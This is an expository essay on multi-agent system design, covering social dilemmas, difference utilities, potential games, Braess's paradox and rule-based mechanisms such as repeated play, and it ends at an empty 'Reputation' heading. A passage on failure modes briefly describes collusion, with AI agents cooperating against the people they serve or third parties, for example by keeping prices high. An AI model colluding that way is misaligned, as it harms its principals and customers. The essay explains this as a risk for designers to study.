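# Designing multi-agent systems in which self-interested agents cooperate without exploitation or negligence

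## The design problem: when each agent does its best and the group does badly

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers that act in one environment and affect one another's results. They can be people, firms or robots, but most recent work is about computer programs, particularly those that run on large language models and trade, negotiate, write software or book appointments on someone's behalf. *Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013) calls the part of the environment that an agent can change its "sphere of influence", and notes that these spheres may coincide. When they do, what one agent gets depends on what the others do.

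A group of self-interested agents can do badly even when each member does well by its own standard. Two fishing crews that each take the catch that pays best this year can empty a lake that would have fed both for decades. This can happen without either crew being malicious or miscalculating, which is why the textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* warns that making each AI system reliable on its own is not enough. Anyone who wants the group to succeed has to work on the agents' goals or incentives. The vocabulary for this comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other agents' choices.

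### Agents, utilities and goals

An agent is anything that chooses among actions according to some preference over the results, such as a courier picking a route or a program bidding in an auction. Game theorists usually describe such agents as self-interested. In *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the term to mean only that an agent has its own description of which states of the world it likes, and acts on it. The agent need not want to harm anyone or care only about itself. A program whose whole purpose is to get food to one flooded town is self-interested in this sense, and it will compete for trucks with a program that serves the next town.

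Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. When results are uncertain, the agent calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. Calling an agent rational only means that it picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a courier gets a utility of 6 from the slow road for certain, and from the fast road either 10 or, if there is a traffic jam, 0. If the chance of a jam is 50%, the fast road has an expected utility of 5, so the courier takes the slow one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval*, a comparison of language models in cooperation games, that the theory assumes utilities include everything the agent cares about. If an agent cares about its partner, its utilities already reflect that.

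Engineers often start from a goal instead of a utility. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, treat a goal as the set of world states that satisfy it. In their example, a husband wants to be at work, and any state in which he is there satisfies his goal, wherever the car ends up. His wife wants to be at her own workplace, and the couple has one car. Each one's best plan, if alone, would be to take the car, but they can't both carry out that plan. They can still both reach their goals if he drives her to her job and then goes on to his, although he has to make a detour that he would not have made without her.

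In the example, both spouses accept the same final state but can still disagree about who does the extra driving. Zlotkin and Rosenschein say that each agent's role in a joint plan has a cost, and that an agent prefers joint plans in which its own role has a lower cost. A designer who specifies only the desired states leaves out these costs, which are what the agents will quarrel over.

The system goal, G, is the measure the designer uses to judge the group's result. For the couple, G might be total minutes on the road; for a fleet of delivery robots, it might be the number of parcels that arrive by noon. G is often the sum of the agents' utilities, but it may be that no agent cares about G.

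### The prisoner's dilemma

Two agents each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the agent that chooses the row, and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tewolde and colleagues use these payoffs, which mean that an agent that cooperates gives up 1 so that its partner receives 2. For example, two firms' programs might share a customer database, and each could spend time correcting the records the other relies on.

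An agent's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, taking the others' strategies as fixed. Here, defecting is the best response both to a cooperator, where it earns 3 instead of 2, and to a defector, where it earns 1 instead of 0. This makes defection a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best response to anything the others might do. An agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict what its partner will do.

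A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, writes the condition as

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$, where $s_{-i}^*$ stands for what all the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma only mutual defection passes this test. Many situations have several equilibria and no dominant strategy. If everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left, and the same holds the other way round.

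A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises both agents' payoffs from 1 to 2. An outcome that allows no such change is Pareto-optimal. This is a weak standard. The outcome in which one agent gets 3 and the other 0 also meets it, because every alternative leaves the defector worse off. Mutual defection, the outcome two rational agents reach, is the only one of the four in the table that is not Pareto-optimal.

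This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. When Tewolde and colleagues told language models to maximise their own points in a single round of this game and others like it, the recent models defected nearly every time.

A mechanism is a rule or institution added to an interaction that changes the agents' incentives. Suppose the two agents sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator gives that cooperator 2 points. A lone defector now keeps 1 instead of 3, and its partner gets 2 instead of 0. Each agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does, so cooperation is now dominant. Since both cooperate, the transfer never happens. In economics, "mechanism design" often means building a whole game from scratch. Tewolde and colleagues use "mechanism" more narrowly, for additions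 that keep the agents' original moves available and add no utility. The contract fits this definition because it only moves points from one agent to the other. A bare promise to cooperate doesn't fit because it leaves the payoffs unchanged, so an agent that makes one still gains by defecting.

### Two meanings of "individually rational"

A choice is individually rational if it maximises the agent's own expected utility, but economists also call a deal individually rational if no agent does worse by joining than by staying out. "Participation condition" is a clearer name for the requirement on deals.

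In the prisoner's dilemma, an outcome can meet the participation condition even though neither agent maximised its own utility. Suppose an agent gets 1 by staying out, the same as from mutual defection. If both agents cooperate, each gets 2, which meets the condition, although either could have got more by defecting. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0, which is less than it would have got by defecting or by staying out.

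Confusing them leads to bad designs in at least two ways. One is to assume that a high total will keep everybody on board. Baumann notes that maximising the sum of utilities sometimes violates individual rationality, by which he means the participation condition. To see how, raise the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 5. Now the outcome 5, 0 has a higher total than 2, 2, and a designer who looks only at the total would ask one agent to accept 0 so that the other can have 5. With 1 available outside, that agent leaves. (Baumann's definition of a social dilemma excludes this case. It requires mutual cooperation to beat an even chance of being either party to a lone defection, and 2 beats 1.5 in the original game but not 2.5 in the altered one.)

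The opposite error is to fix the incentives inside the system but neglect the incentive to join it. A platform that fines every defection 2 points makes cooperation dominant among its members. If it also charges each member 1.5 points to join, members get 0.5 each, and rational agents never sign up.

### The public goods game

Here three agents each hold 1 unit. Each either keeps it or puts it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.5, and all three then share it equally, whether or not they contributed. If $c_i$ is 1 for a contributor and 0 otherwise, agent $i$ receives

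$$u_i = 1 - c_i + \frac{1.5}{3}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3).$$

| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

If all contribute, each gets 1.5. If none does, each gets 1. A lone free-rider, an agent that shares the common benefit but not the cost, gets 2. Keeping the unit is better by 0.5 in every row, so it is the dominant choice. A contributed unit returns only half a unit to the contributor and gives half a unit to each of the other two agents. Each contribution therefore raises the group's total by 0.5 but lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.5. The same tension exists for any number of agents $n$ as long as the multiplier lies between 1 and $n$.

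Adding a third player spreads the harm of defection more thinly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector's partner loses 2 and knows who caused the loss. Here, each of the other players loses 0.5 when one agent withholds its unit. If the group grows to thirty agents and the multiplier stays at 1.5, each of the others loses only 0.05, which hardly anyone would notice. Tewolde and colleagues mention Wikipedia and open-source software as goods of this kind.

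### The stag hunt

Two agents can each work alone on a small task, or go together for a large one that needs both of them.

| | Partner hunts | Partner works alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Work alone | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent whose partner hunts has no reason to desert, since it gets 2 by hunting and 1 by working alone. Mutual hunting is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Both agents working alone is also an equilibrium, because an agent that hunts alone gets nothing. An agent that puts probability $p$ on its partner's hunting expects $2p$ from hunting and 1 from working alone, so it should hunt only if $p$ is above one half. Two rational agents that each put $p$ below one half will work alone and get 1 each.

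To compare the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma, Baumann calls the gain from defecting on a cooperator "greed" and the gain from defecting on a defector "fear". In the prisoner's dilemma, greed is 3 − 2 = 1 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1. In the stag hunt, greed is 1 − 2 = −1 and fear is still 1. Baumann counts the stag hunt as a social dilemma because fear alone can be a reason to defect. Tewolde and colleagues class it as a coordination problem, separate from their four dilemmas. The second usage is more helpful for design, because reassuring agents that their partners will cooperate is enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agent defects even if it is sure its partner will cooperate.

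How far talk can provide the reassurance depends on seemingly minor details of the payoffs. With the payoffs above, an agent that plans to work alone gets 1 whatever its partner does, so it has no reason to promise falsely that it will hunt, and its partner can believe the promise. In Baumann's version of the game, an agent that works alone gets 3 if its partner hunts and 1 if not. Such an agent benefits from persuading its partner to hunt, so the partner has less reason to believe its promise.

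### Selfishness, negligence, exploitation and miscoordination

People tend to run these four together when a group fails, and they need different remedies.

How selfish an agent is depends on what its utility counts. Suppose an agent's utility is its own payoff plus a fraction $w$ of its partner's. If cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, it cooperates only if $2w$ exceeds 1. A fully selfish agent has $w = 0$ and defects. An agent with $w = 0.4$ is much less selfish, but it also defects. Unselfish agents can face the dilemma too. The two flood-relief programs are not selfish in any ordinary sense, but they can wreck each other's deliveries as thoroughly as two profiteers could.

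Negligence means withholding effort, care or information that the common goal needs, because the agent would bear the burden of providing it alone, while the group shares the loss. The public goods game models this well. Suppose three agents maintain the same software, and each can contribute one unit, an hour of careful checking. An agent that skips its hour gains 0.5 units, and each colleague loses 0.5. The agent isn't hostile to its colleagues, and it may even share their goal, if the effort is a private burden.

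Exploitation is different because it depends on another agent's behaviour. The exploiter gains at that agent's expense by using its predictable choices, trust or weak position. An agent that defects because it knows its partner will cooperate is exploiting that partner. An agent that defects because it expects its partner to defect makes the same move, but does so to avoid a payoff of 0. Someone who sees only the move cannot tell whether the agent was exploiting its partner or protecting itself, and a designer who punishes both alike will punish some agents for defending themselves.

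Exploitation also comes in degrees, and the participation condition rules out only some of them. In the public goods game with one free-rider, the two contributors get 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed, so they lose only the gains from cooperation. With two free-riders, the remaining contributor gets 0.5 and would have done better by not participating.

Agents can miscoordinate even when their interests don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define miscoordination as a failure to align behaviour despite having the same clear objective. They demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model. They trained one copy on American driving conventions, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they move left. Either rule works if every driver follows it, but the pair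 failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the special training. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but a more capable driver with the wrong country's rule and no time to talk would have the same problem. When there is time, one agent can simply announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none has any reason to lie or deviate. The stag hunt is similar, but the agents' interests only mostly coincide, and each risks ending up as the lone hunter.

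Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting (one where interests partly overlap and partly clash) that is not Pareto-optimal. By that definition, two agents that quietly defect on each other are in conflict. They also describe the opposite failure, collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of those they serve or of third parties. For example, two sellers that keep prices high together escape their own prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. A designer therefore has to ask whose interests the payoffs leave out before trying to get the agents to cooperate.

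### What a designer can change

A designer has roughly four levers: the agents' goals, the rules between them, the organisation of their work, and their dispositions.

Changing the agents' goals is the most direct approach. If both agents in the prisoner's dilemma have the group's total as their utility, each gets 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 if one of them defects and 2 if both do. Cooperation is then dominant and no contract is necessary. Rules change the consequences, as the side payment did, and leave the agents' preferences alone. Organising the work means settling who does what and when. The couple with one car need a joint plan that names the driver and the order of the stops, while the stag hunters may only need one of them to be appointed to speak first. Dispositions are tendencies that an agent keeps across situations, such as patience or a dislike of unequal results. Hammond and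 colleagues cite experiments in which both traits made simulated learning agents more cooperative. The line between goals and dispositions is blurry, since an agent that dislikes inequality has, strictly speaking, a different utility function, but in practice a goal usually belongs to a task and a disposition to the agent.

A single owner who deploys all the agents can use all four, and can even order one agent to take a loss for the sake of G.

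Hammond and colleagues think that modifying agents' objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently. No firm will let a rival's engineer set its purchasing program's objectives. A partial exception comes from results they cite, in which owners can guarantee a Pareto improvement by instructing their agents to pursue something other than the owners' true objectives. But the owners have to give these instructions themselves, and each will want to see its own gain first.

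Rules are the design tool that survives best when agents have different owners. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that separate, self-interested designers build the agents, and they distinguish the protocol, which is like the rules of chess, from the strategy, which is like a player's way of choosing moves. Owners keep control of strategy but can still agree on a protocol. A good protocol is stable, meaning that no owner gains by building a more manipulative agent. Somebody must be able to enforce the rules, and the participation condition, which a single owner could ignore, must now be met because any owner can take its agent elsewhere.

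A designer can still propose roles to other people's agents but cannot assign them. An owner whose agent always has to take the longer route will withdraw it unless someone pays for the extra fuel.

Whoever trains the agents shapes their dispositions. Because many agents derive from the same few base models, a model developer may have some influence over systems it doesn't own, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that changes to training data or methods could reduce traits such as vengefulness. Tewolde and colleagues are more sceptical of prompting or training models to be cooperative, because it depends on users and providers choosing to do so. An owner whose cooperative agent loses money to uncooperative ones has good reason to instruct it otherwise.

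## The first view: give each agent a goal that serves the whole

The most direct remedy for a social dilemma is to give agents goals that prevent it from arising. A designer who writes the agents' code can choose utilities under which each agent's best choice for itself is also good for the group. If this works, nobody has to supervise, fine or bargain with the agents.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) argues for this approach at length. Wolpert and Tumer worked at NASA and had in mind systems such as satellite constellations and planetary rovers, whose parts can't all communicate with one another and which no central computer can direct. Engineers usually model such a system in detail and tune the interactions by hand, which is laborious and fails when the model is wrong. Wolpert and Tumer propose giving each part a learning algorithm and a well-chosen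 utility instead. They compare the designer to an anti-trust regulator, who has to add penalties to the goals firms already have. Artificial agents have no goals until someone writes their utilities, so the designer doesn't need auctions or other devices to make them reveal their preferences honestly.

### Sharing the system goal

The simplest choice is to make the system goal, G, every agent's utility. If G is the sum of the payoffs, this removes the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that cooperates always adds 1 to G, as the totals of 4, 3 and 2 showed. It is not enough for the agents' utilities to add up to G, since they did in the original game and both agents defected. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of rush-hour drivers, who each try to get home quickly and together bring traffic to a standstill, even if G is just the sum of their utilities. Cooperation depends on whether an agent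 gains when it changes its own action in a way that helps the group.

Sharing G works well with two agents, but in a large group, an agent that learns by trial and error has trouble inferring from its reward which of its actions were good. Suppose 100 agents make contributions that add up to G and vary independently from round to round with a standard deviation of 1. The contributions of the other 99 then have a combined standard deviation of √99, or about 10. If an agent finds an action worth one extra unit to the group, it has to detect that difference despite variation about ten times as large. To detect it at two standard errors, the agent would have to try the old action and the new one about 800 times each. That number grows in proportion to the size of the group, and the calculation generously assumes that the other agents aren't changing their behaviour in the meantime.

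The noise still does harm after the learning is over, as Wolpert and Tumer point out, because most of what determines an agent's utility is then outside its control and it can't easily tell which action is best today. Someone also has to tell every agent what G is, which in a large data network means sending each router the performance of the entire network at every step. (A shared reward can also produce "lazy agents", which collect it without contributing.)

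### The difference utility

A better choice is to pay each agent only for the difference it makes. The difference utility of agent $i$ is

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's action, $a_{-i}$ is what all the others did, and $c_i$ is a fixed default action. The second term is the value that G would have had if the agent had taken the default and everything else had stayed the same. Wolpert and Tumer call their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

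In the public goods game with three agents, G is 3 plus 0.5 for each contributor. Suppose the default action is to keep one's unit. If an agent contributes, replacing its action with the default lowers G by 0.5, so its difference utility is 0.5. If it keeps its unit, the replacement changes nothing, so its difference utility is 0. Contributing therefore raises an agent's difference utility by 0.5, whereas it lowered the agent's original payoff by 0.5, whatever the other two do.

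In the group of 100, the other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel. When an agent finds an action worth one more unit, its utility rises by exactly 1, and it needs to try each action only once.

The default can be any fixed action. If it were "contribute" in the public goods game, contributors would get 0 and free-riders −0.5, which leaves the same gap. The default term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so it can't change which action is best. The choice of default can still affect how much of the noise cancels when the total isn't just the sum of the agents' separate contributions.

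An agent's action may also affect what other agents do later. Wolpert and Tumer therefore reset not only the action but everything it influenced, which they call the agent's effect set. They take the record of what happened, set the entries in the effect set to zero and recalculate G. The designer doesn't need to model how events would have unfolded without the agent, but does need to know which entries belong in the set.

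### Factoredness and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer propose two tests for a utility. It is *factored* if, with the other agents' actions held fixed, any change in the agent's own action raises its utility exactly when it raises G. In symbols, for any two actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$,

$$\operatorname{sgn}[g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - g_i(a_i, a_{-i})] = \operatorname{sgn}[G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})],$$

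where $g_i$ is the agent's utility and sgn is the sign of a number. *Learnability* is how strongly the utility responds to changes in the agent's own action, divided by how strongly it responds to changes in everyone else's. The public goods game separates three candidates:

| Utility given to the agent | Change if the agent contributes | Change if one other agent contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
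| Own payoff | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference utility | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent's own payoff is not factored. G is factored, but every other agent's choice affects G as much as the agent's own choice does. The difference utility is factored and, in this game, perfectly learnable.

The two properties can conflict. Suppose two agents each pick a number, and G is the product. The first agent should pick a higher number only if the second agent's number is positive. A utility that ignored the second agent would be perfectly learnable, but it would sometimes reward the first agent for lowering G. The difference utility doesn't help much here, because with a default of 0 its second term vanishes, leaving G. Wolpert and Tumer advise designers to accept a compromise and to insist more on factoredness as the agents approach an equilibrium, so that the agents don't settle in the wrong place.

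Factoredness is also no protection for individual agents. It allows one agent to ruin another as long as G goes up.

### The bar problem

Wolpert and Tumer compared the candidates on a version of a puzzle by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Each of 168 agents picks one night of the week to visit a bar. A night with $y$ visitors is worth $y e^{-y/6}$ to the group. This value is highest at six visitors a night, or 42 a week, so there are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold. After each visit, an agent adjusts its estimate of how rewarding that night is. It favours the nights with the highest estimates and experiments less over time.

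When each agent's reward was an equal share of the value of the night it attended, the group did badly and got worse as the agents learned. The share is $e^{-y/6}$ when $y$ agents attend, which is largest on the emptiest night, so the agents have reason to spread out until 24 attend each night. No agent then gains by moving, and the week is worth about 3.1. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, which makes the week worth about 13.2.

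Agents rewarded with G took 6,500 weeks to find the best arrangement, more than 30 times as long as agents rewarded with the difference utility. In an easier version where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as with the difference utility. These are averages over 50 runs. The difference utility also required less information, since each agent needed to know only the attendance on its own night.

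The 132 agents on the crowded night stay because each gets a difference utility of about 0 there and would get about −0.03 by joining a night that already has six visitors. With equal shares, the same move would raise an agent's reward from almost nothing to 0.31, and it would leave at once. Human customers would leave too, since the arrangement depends on agents that don't care about their own evening.

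### Potential games and the wrong equilibrium

Agents that keep adjusting to one another might never stop. For example, two players of rock-paper-scissors who take turns switching to the winning move will cycle forever. This can't happen in a potential game. A game is an exact potential game if a single function of everybody's actions, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's own utility whenever that agent alone changes its action. If the agents have difference utilities, G is a potential, because an agent's default term stays the same when that agent switches.

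Suppose the agents take turns, and each switches actions only if it gains. Every switch then raises the potential, so the group can never return to a combination of actions it has left. If there are finitely many combinations, the switching must end, and it can end only at a Nash equilibrium.

This makes potential games attractive in game-theoretic control, a branch of engineering in which the designer sets up a game whose players, such as robots or power stations, solve a control problem by playing it. Li and colleagues describe how to derive each agent's objective from the system goal so that the result is a potential game or has a similar structure. The engineer can then use any learning algorithm that converges in such games. Li and colleagues also try to minimise the information each agent needs, and argue that in many settings the resulting controllers tolerate delays, unsynchronised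 clocks and failed components.

But the equilibrium may be bad. In the stag hunt, the payoffs add up to 4 if both agents hunt, 2 if both work alone, and 1 if only one hunts. If both agents have G as their utility and start by working alone, an agent that switches to hunting lowers G from 2 to 1. Neither switches, so the group stays at 2 when it could have 4. The difference utility has the same problem, because a lone hunter gets 1 − 2 = −1.

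Sharing the goal does make hunting less risky. An agent that thinks its partner will hunt with probability $p$ expects a G of $1 + 3p$ if it hunts and $2 - p$ if it works alone, so it should hunt if $p$ is above one quarter, compared with one half under the original payoffs. Agents that experiment enough in the early rounds are therefore more likely to reach the better equilibrium, although this is not guaranteed.

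In their later work on routing, *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) write that in a certain sense a factored system can't suffer a tragedy of the commons. This is true only in the narrow sense that the best outcome is always an equilibrium, and there may be other equilibria. Li and colleagues go further and seek objectives whose equilibria coincide with the best values of the system goal. The two coincide if G is a smooth, dome-shaped function of the agents' actions and each agent can vary its action freely and continuously, because then the only point that no agent can improve on alone is the top of the dome. The stag hunt doesn't meet these conditions, because it has two peaks with a dip between them.

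The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses by settling at an equilibrium. When agents are minimizing costs, it is the total cost at an equilibrium (usually the worst one) divided by the lowest total cost they could have achieved. A value of 1 means the group loses nothing.

*Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou et al., 2023) gives an example with four drivers who can each take one of two routes. Each route has a fixed leg that takes 45 minutes and a congestible leg that takes 10 minutes for every car on it. With two cars on each route, every driver needs 65 minutes. Then a new link, which takes no time to cross, lets drivers combine the two congestible legs. Even with all four cars on it, a congestible leg takes only 40 minutes, so it is always faster than a fixed leg. All four drivers therefore use both congestible legs and need 80 minutes.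 They would still need only 65 if they ignored the link and kept two cars on each route, so the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. This is Braess's paradox, in which an additional road makes every journey slower.

### The routing experiments

Wolpert and Tumer tested whether difference utilities avoid the paradox in simulated data networks of five to eighteen routers, where an agent at each router chooses the next stop for its packets. In the conventional system, each agent had data on recent loads across the network and sent its packets by the lowest-cost route. In the other system, each agent had a difference utility, which it estimated by looking up the most similar situation in its past. The default case was a crude one that erased all traffic in the current wave bound for the same destination. They ran both systems on each network before and after adding links, and averaged the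 cost per packet over 20 runs. The table shows results at one load for each of three networks.

| Network and load | Shortest path, before and after | Difference utility, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootes, 2 and 1 | 8.07, then 10.40 | 8.07, then 7.88 |
| Hex, 4 | 72.00, then 87.37 | 72.25, then 73.41 |
| Ray, 4 and 4 | 165.4, then 197.7 | 166.0, then 165.6 |

Wolpert and Tumer report results for 26 combinations of network, cost function and load. The new links raised the average cost in 18 of them with shortest-path routing and in 5 with difference utilities. Those five increases were all below 8%. Wolpert and Tumer say that shortest-path routing cost up to 32% more than difference utilities, but the gap was 41% at the lightest load on the Bootes network (8.35 against 5.93).

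These results are weaker evidence than they look. The learning algorithm was so simple that Wolpert and Tumer let a version with full knowledge of the loads make about half of the routers' decisions, as a stand-in for a better learner. Without that help, the system did about as well as shortest-path routing on the Hex network and worse on the Ray network. They didn't test routers that had G as their reward, so the bar problem is better evidence that a difference utility beats a shared G. The routing experiments show that routers can do a lot of damage by minimising their own packets' costs, and that a difference utility can prevent most of that damage if the routers can estimate the utility.

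### Adjusting existing goals automatically

Often the agents already have goals, and the designer wants to change those goals as little as possible. Gemp and colleagues developed a method for this called D3C (Decentralised, Differentiable, Dynamic Compromise), which Kwon and colleagues describe and extend. Each agent starts with a loss to minimise, such as its commuting time. It then passes fractions of its loss to the others and takes on fractions of theirs. D3C learns these fractions while the system runs, adjusting them to reduce the price of anarchy. The fractions of each agent's loss usually have to add up to one, a constraint called budget balance, so that sharing losses doesn't change their total. A penalty discourages large departures from the original goals.

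Kwon and colleagues use a smooth version of the prisoner's dilemma to show how this works. Each of two agents picks a level of cooperation $x$ between 0 and 1, and the first agent's loss is $x_1^2 + (x_2 - 1)^2$. If each minimizes only its own loss, both pick 0 and each has a loss of 1. If they split all losses equally, both pick one half and each has a loss of 0.5, which is the lowest they can both reach.

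They then asked which other outcomes a designer could bring about by choosing the fractions. With budget balance, the agents' levels of cooperation must both be below one half, both above it or both equal to it. If agents may also discard part of their losses, the designer can bring about any outcome. Runs of D3C, repeated with three random seeds, agreed with the mathematics and came fairly close even to some of the unreachable targets. A stronger penalty for changing the original goals made the results worse for the group goal and, in most cases, for the agents.

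Mixing goals also has no effect when all the agents have the same goal, because any weighted average of identical goals is that same goal. In the two-player zero-sum game that Kwon and colleagues analyse, where one agent's loss is the other's gain, no budget-balanced mixture moves the players towards the equilibrium.

On the four-driver network, Kwon and colleagues trained the system for different group goals, including average commuting time, equality of commuting times and low emissions. It generally scored best on whichever goal they had trained it for. The exception was average commuting time, which was lower when the goal also included equality.

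### What the designer must compute, know and control

One objection is that nobody can reliably work out the default case. The designer has to know whom an agent's action affects, and a wrong guess can make a difference utility reward the wrong behaviour. Wolpert and Tumer constructed an example of this. A leader chooses night 0 or night 1, and two followers always copy it. G is 1 if all three go on night 1 and 0 if all go on night 0. Suppose the designer forgets about the followers and resets only the leader's choice to 0. When the leader chooses night 1, the second term of the difference utility then contains a combination that can never occur, with the leader on night 0 and the followers on night 1. If the formula for G assigns that combination a value of 2, the leader gets 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing night 1, the right choice, and 0 for choosing night 0.

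In simulations with such payoffs and randomly guessed effect sets, performance started low and declined. Wolpert and Tumer then had the program track which agents' choices moved together. At week 500, it put the two agents most closely correlated with each agent into that agent's effect set, and performance jumped to the optimum. This was an easy case because followers copied their leader exactly and the program knew there were two followers. Correlation would be less informative if many agents reacted to the same outside event.

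The information problem is smaller than it appears, at least when G is a sum of local parts. In the routing networks, each router could calculate its own part of the difference utility and pass it along, much as routers already do with their routing tables.

The objection that the designer has to know G is harder to answer. Wolpert and Tumer take G as given, and their method doesn't test whether it is the right measure. If G is wrong, good utilities do more harm, because the agents pursue it more effectively. A designer who hadn't thought about the 132 agents in the overcrowded bar would still get that arrangement. Kwon and colleagues show that a designer can put equality or emissions into the group goal, but someone still has to think of them and decide how much they count. Checking the result in advance is also difficult, because it requires predicting the equilibrium, and computer scientists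 know of no fast general method for finding one.

The most serious objection is that the designer has to control every agent's goal. Gershenson's *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems* partly addresses this. He gives each agent a satisfaction between 0 and 1 and looks for "friction", in which raising one agent's satisfaction lowers that of the others by more. To reduce friction, he adds mediators, such as traffic lights, which constrain the agents without changing their goals.

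His formula for the friction that agent $i$ causes in a system of $n$ agents is

$$\phi_i = \frac{-\Delta\sigma_i - (n-1)\,\Delta\sigma_{sys}}{n},$$

where $\Delta\sigma_i$ is the change in the agent's satisfaction and $\Delta\sigma_{sys}$ the change in the system's. It doesn't quite match his description. Take the public goods game when all three contribute, and let satisfaction be the payoff divided by 2 and the system's satisfaction the average. An agent that stops contributing gains 0.25, and the average falls by about 0.083. The formula gives about −0.03, and Gershenson reads negative friction as synergy, although the other two agents together lost twice as much as the free-rider gained. The agent's own gain counts once in the average and again on its own. The difference utility doesn't have this flaw, and falls by 0.5 when the agent stops contributing.

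The traffic lights themselves are a better argument for his approach. In Gershenson's simulation, each light has the goal of clearing cars quickly. It adds up the cars approaching its red side over time and switches when the count reaches a threshold. This makes cars bunch into convoys, and the convoys coordinate the lights, which never communicate directly. An early version did poorly in dense traffic because the lights switched too often, so he added a minimum time between changes. A later version, which also avoids splitting convoys, raised average speed by about 30% and halved the number of stopped cars compared with lights on fixed schedules. He had not tried it on real streets. A city owns its traffic lights, so it can use this approach without changing the drivers' goals.

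Kwon and colleagues concede that replacing individual goals with a shared one doesn't cure Braess's paradox, since drivers want to shorten their own commute, not the average one. One way to change their minds would be to pay them their difference utilities in money, but the payments may exceed the value the agents produce. If both agents hunt in the stag hunt, each has a difference utility of 4 − 1 = 3, so the designer would owe them 6 for a hunt that yields 4. This doesn't matter for software with a single owner, because a reward is only a number in a program, but if the agents belong to different firms, somebody has to provide the other 2.

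## The second view: change the rules so that cooperation pays

A designer who can't choose the agents' goals can instead change the consequences of their actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent defects because its payoff is 1 higher than if it cooperates. Any rule that lowers a defector's payoff by more than 1, now or later, removes that reason.

The main attraction of this approach is that it should work even among fully optimised agents that seek only their own good, which is why Tewolde and colleagues describe it as morality-agnostic. It should also become more reliable as agents become more capable, since a more capable selfish agent is better at noticing that cooperation is in its interest. Under good rules, cooperative agents earn the most, so their owners have no reason to make them less cooperative. Human societies already depend on rules in this way. Baumann gives the example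 of police and courts, which have greatly reduced violence by changing its consequences.

However, many changes to the rules don't make cooperation pay. Tewolde and colleagues list three: letting the agents talk beforehand, letting one agent commit itself publicly before the other moves, and having a third party recommend actions. Defecting remains dominant under all of them. If one agent binds itself to cooperate, for example, its partner defects and gets 3. The mechanisms that do work are repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts.

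### Repetition

Suppose that after each round the same two agents play again with probability δ, so that neither knows which round is the last. Both use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. An agent that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, whereas an agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round. Cooperating is therefore a best response if

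$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. When δ is exactly 1/2, the agents play one more round on average, so a defector's average later loss of 1 equals the 1 it gained by defecting.

The threat is credible because an agent that expects permanent defection does best by defecting too. This makes the pair of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that they form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the agents never reach. If the agents knew that the tenth round was the last, they would both defect in it. Nothing they did in the ninth round could then affect the tenth, so they would defect in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first.

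Grim trigger also lets a single mistake end cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but after one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat agents take turns defecting on each other and average 1.5 a round instead of 2. A milder threat is to defect for $k$ rounds and then forgive. This deters defection if δ + δ² + … + δᵏ is at least 1. With δ = 0.8, one round of punishment is too little (0.8) and two are enough (1.44). With δ = 1/2, only the permanent threat works.

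### Reputation

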